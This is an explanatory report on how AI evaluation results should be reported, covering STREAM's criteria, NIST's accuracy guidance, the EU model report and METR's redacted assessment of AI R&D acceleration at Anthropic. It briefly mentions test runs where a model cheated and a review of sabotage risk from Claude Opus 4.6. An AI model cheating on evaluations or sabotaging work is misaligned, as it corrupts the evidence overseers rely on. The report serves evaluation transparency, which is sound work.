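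Longer tasks add data at the top of the curve, but their lengths are harder to establish because few people can spend weeks on a test. Open-ended tasks raise the problem of grading again. A human expert can recognise a good solution that automatic tests don't cover, but experts also disagree, as they did in TASTE.

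## STREAM and NIST: what an evaluation report should state

The scaffold, the memory limit and the number of runs can all change a test score, but readers learn about them only if the developer reports them. Developers publish most of their safety results in *system cards*, also called model reports, which they release with a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what these reports should contain. It covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though much of it also applies to other dangerous abilities.

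### The 28 criteria

STREAM has 28 criteria. Three concern the threat the test addresses, nine how the test was built and graded, three how testers drew out the model's abilities, three the results, five the comparison with people or other models, and five the conclusions. Some are alternatives, because human-graded and model-graded tests require different details. Usually 19 to 23 apply to a single test.

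The three lead authors each wrote a draft, starting from a checklist that a co-author had made for earlier reports, and then merged the drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to score two real model reports, to see whether their scores would be similar.

Each criterion has a minimum and a list of further details. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum, a full point if it also gives most or all of the further details, and nothing if it misses the minimum. Information the developer published elsewhere doesn't count. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. This standard is strict but sensible, because if only the total score mattered, a developer could make up for a missing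 confidence interval with a good description of its graders.

The score says nothing about safety. A developer that fully describes a poor test can get full marks.

Under one criterion, the developer should state which results would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether it chose those thresholds before the test. In an invented example, a score below 60 percent, the level of science undergraduates, rules out expert skill at solving laboratory problems, while a higher score means more testing is needed. Other criteria cover what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion and how long its staff had to consider the results before release. For some past models, staff had only days or hours.

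The paper's own sample answers contain the kind of error the standard is meant to expose. One gives a fictional model a mean score of 47.3 percent over ten runs, with a 95 percent interval of 42.1 to 52.5. A later table gives the same mean and interval for five runs. With the paper's standard deviation of 8.2 points, that interval fits ten runs, and five runs would give about 40 to 55.

### Which accuracy the interval describes

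That interval seems to cover only the variation between runs of the same questions. NIST, the American government's standards institute, addressed this problem in a February 2026 report. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3) explains that evaluators often publish a score without saying which of two quantities it estimates. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the particular questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

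The small DeepSeek model averaged 28.7 percent on AIME. With ten runs, its interval is about 26 to 32 percent for benchmark accuracy and 15 to 42 percent for generalized accuracy. The usual standard error formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a fixed set of questions even when there is no good evidence that they would differ on another set.

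Safety claims usually need generalized accuracy, since an attacker won't ask the exact questions in the test. Suppose the 60 percent threshold applied to STREAM's invented model, and the choice of questions added a standard error of 6 points. The interval would widen to about 34 to 60 percent, which would no longer clearly rule out the dangerous ability. Benchmark accuracy is enough for narrower purposes, such as checking whether an update changed a model's performance on the same questions.

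Neither interval helps if the questions are a poor sample of the real danger. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside evaluators, warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards testing abilities that are easy for a machine to score.

NIST also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it is

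log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance that a particular AI model answers a particular question correctly. An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73 percent chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27 percent chance on one of difficulty 2. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. NIST applied it to 22 AI models on three benchmarks and got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than with simpler methods. In return, evaluators have to make more assumptions, although they can check some of them.

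On GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulties that the question writers had assigned. This is a problem for safety arguments of the form "the model failed an easy test, so it can't do the hard thing", because a test that is easy for people may not be easy for a model.

### The same items in different guidance

A separate NIST document, AI 800-2, covers how to run and report automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented it in January 2026 as a draft of voluntary practices. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives similar advice for all kinds of evaluation. The table's NIST entries combine the statistical report with the draft as described in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public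 Draft* (2026).

| Item | STREAM's minimum | Added for full credit | NIST and ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | Questions the model answered | Length of the full test and how testers chose a subset | NIST: consider publishing results for each question |
| Number of runs | Not required | Runs per model | NIST: a setting that balances cost against uncertainty |
| Statistic | The most suitable one, usually the mean or maximum | Reason for the choice | NIST: define which accuracy the score estimates |
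| Interval | Any suitable measure of uncertainty | Clear figures, not just bars on a graph | NIST: an interval that fits the chosen accuracy |
| Model version | Versions tested, and whether any is the released one | Estimated difference from the released model | ISED: version and settings |
| Scaffold | Whether testers used one, and which tools the model had | Detailed description | NIST: document the test settings |
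| Budget per attempt | Not required | Limits on time or tokens | NIST: document the test settings |
| Exclusions | Not required | Ambiguous questions and refusals, where relevant | NIST: advice on finding faults in the test |

Unlike NIST, the Princeton researchers would make repeated runs a basic requirement. They tested 14 leading models as agents, running each task five times, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. If an agent always fails the same tasks, a company can avoid giving it those tasks, but this doesn't work if the agent fails different ones each time. A single run can't distinguish between these two kinds of agent. STREAM is also too lenient here, since readers need to know the number of runs to interpret an interval properly.

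STREAM has no criterion for runs that testers discard because the machine failed or the model cheated. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment, machine errors stopped as many as 6 percent of the tasks, so counting those tasks as failures rather than excluding them could change the ranking of the leading models.

Whether every model should get the same scaffold and prompts depends on the purpose of the test. The International Network recommends always grading answers the same way, but lets evaluators adapt the prompts to each model when they want to know the most it can do. They should then record each change and its effect on the results. STREAM also tends to favor adapting prompts to each model because it deals with dangerous abilities.

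### The EU's model report

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must submit a Safety and Security Model Report before releasing a model with systemic risk, and must update the report as the risks change. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists the report's contents, including the company's risk analysis, its safeguards, the model's behaviour and the results of outside evaluations.

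The Code's requirements for the tests themselves are more general than STREAM's. According to the International Network, companies must show *internal validity* (the result is sound under the test conditions), *external validity* (it holds outside them) and *reproducibility* (someone else can repeat the test). In practice, reproducibility covers most of the table's rows, because nobody can repeat a test without knowing the model version, the scaffold and the budget. But companies could reasonably disagree about how many questions or runs make a result sound, and under STREAM they at least publish those numbers.

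The Code goes further than STREAM on who does the testing. Companies must have independent outsiders evaluate the model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes exceptions for a model that is "similarly safe" to another that already complies and for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. The first exception depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. A company that relied on it would need generalized accuracy, because similar scores on one small set of questions are weak evidence that two models are similarly safe.

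### Gaps in developers' own reports

McCaslin and colleagues give several examples of what can go wrong in developers' reports. To test its model o3, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice answers in ProtocolQA, a public test about laboratory procedures, with open-ended ones to make it harder and more realistic. This probably improved the test, but the scores can no longer be compared with those on the public version. Under STREAM, a developer should explain such a change and describe how it graded the open-ended answers. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 describes a controlled trial of how much the model helps people plan and acquire biological weapons. Such a trial could provide stronger evidence than any question-and-answer test, but only if outsiders can examine how Anthropic ran it.

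The version of the model tested also matters. Developers may test a model with and without its safeguards, and would normally expect the version without them to score higher on dangerous tasks. But on two chemical and biological tests of an OpenAI model, the version with safeguards did better, possibly because the training that removed the refusals had also weakened the model. A developer that tested only one version could have underestimated the danger.

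A more recent case concerns which models a trend includes. In its system card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR later arrived at 1.9 because it also had data on unreleased models. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure, but leaving out the unreleased models also affects the shape of the trend. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. That reading no longer fits when the unreleased models are included. A system card that gives a rate of improvement should therefore say which models it leaves out.

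### METR's redacted assessment

METR's figure of 1.9 comes from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. For 11 weeks, METR had access to Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

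METR reported its main number well. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the measure (Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks), the starting date and a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for its overall conclusion, which makes sense because the statistical interval can't account for the chance that the index is misleading. METR noted that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

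The reasons behind the number are much harder to check. METR estimated that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from using AI in research, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't see the evidence for the finding that matters most for the future.

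Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish worried about giving others a roadmap partly for safety reasons, since faster progress elsewhere would worsen the risks that concern METR. ETV Bharat quotes him accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and saying that the company is still weighing the pros and cons.

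This argument is serious where the evidence describes a method that rivals could copy. But it is also convenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell which deletions it justifies. METR wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it, so other experts might have read it differently.

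METR's independence therefore matters a great deal. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to models and tokens, some of which it uses for other research. METR was still willing to contradict Anthropic. After comparing the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, it said that the public one understated the acceleration of AI development.

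### Options between full publication and silence

Much of what STREAM asks for needs no secrecy. The number of questions and runs, the interval and the model version reveal neither a training method nor a way to make a weapon. Publishing the test questions is riskier, because some contain dangerous information and developers may train, even accidentally, on any that become public. ISED recommends withholding a large share of them and publishing how the evaluators built and checked the set. Methods for getting past a model's safeguards are also risky to publish, because they amount to instructions for misuse.

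ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. In the EU, the Model Report could serve as the middle level by giving the AI Office details that the public system card leaves out. This helps only if the office has enough specialists to read the report, and it does little for people in countries whose governments receive no such report.

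An outside reviewer can see the full evidence and tell the public whether it supports the company's claims. STREAM accepts this for sensitive details if the report lists what the developer shared and includes a statement from the reviewer. How useful the statement is depends on the reviewer's rights. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's summary, gives the terms of the Anthropic assessment. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether those conclusions relied significantly on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

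Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted text and described the redactions in the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers another Anthropic report, shows the limits of this approach. It found no redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, but Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence that was never public, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A reviewer's terms should cover everything the conclusions rest on, including evidence that was never in the text.

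Companies can also publish a range instead of an exact figure, which works when every value in the range leads to the same decision. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is enough to show that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but it would not settle whether the company had crossed a threshold set at double the old pace. In that case, a reviewer could check the exact figure and publish only the verdict. If a company worries that rivals will copy a method, it could agree to publish the redacted evidence after a fixed delay, once the method is no longer new.
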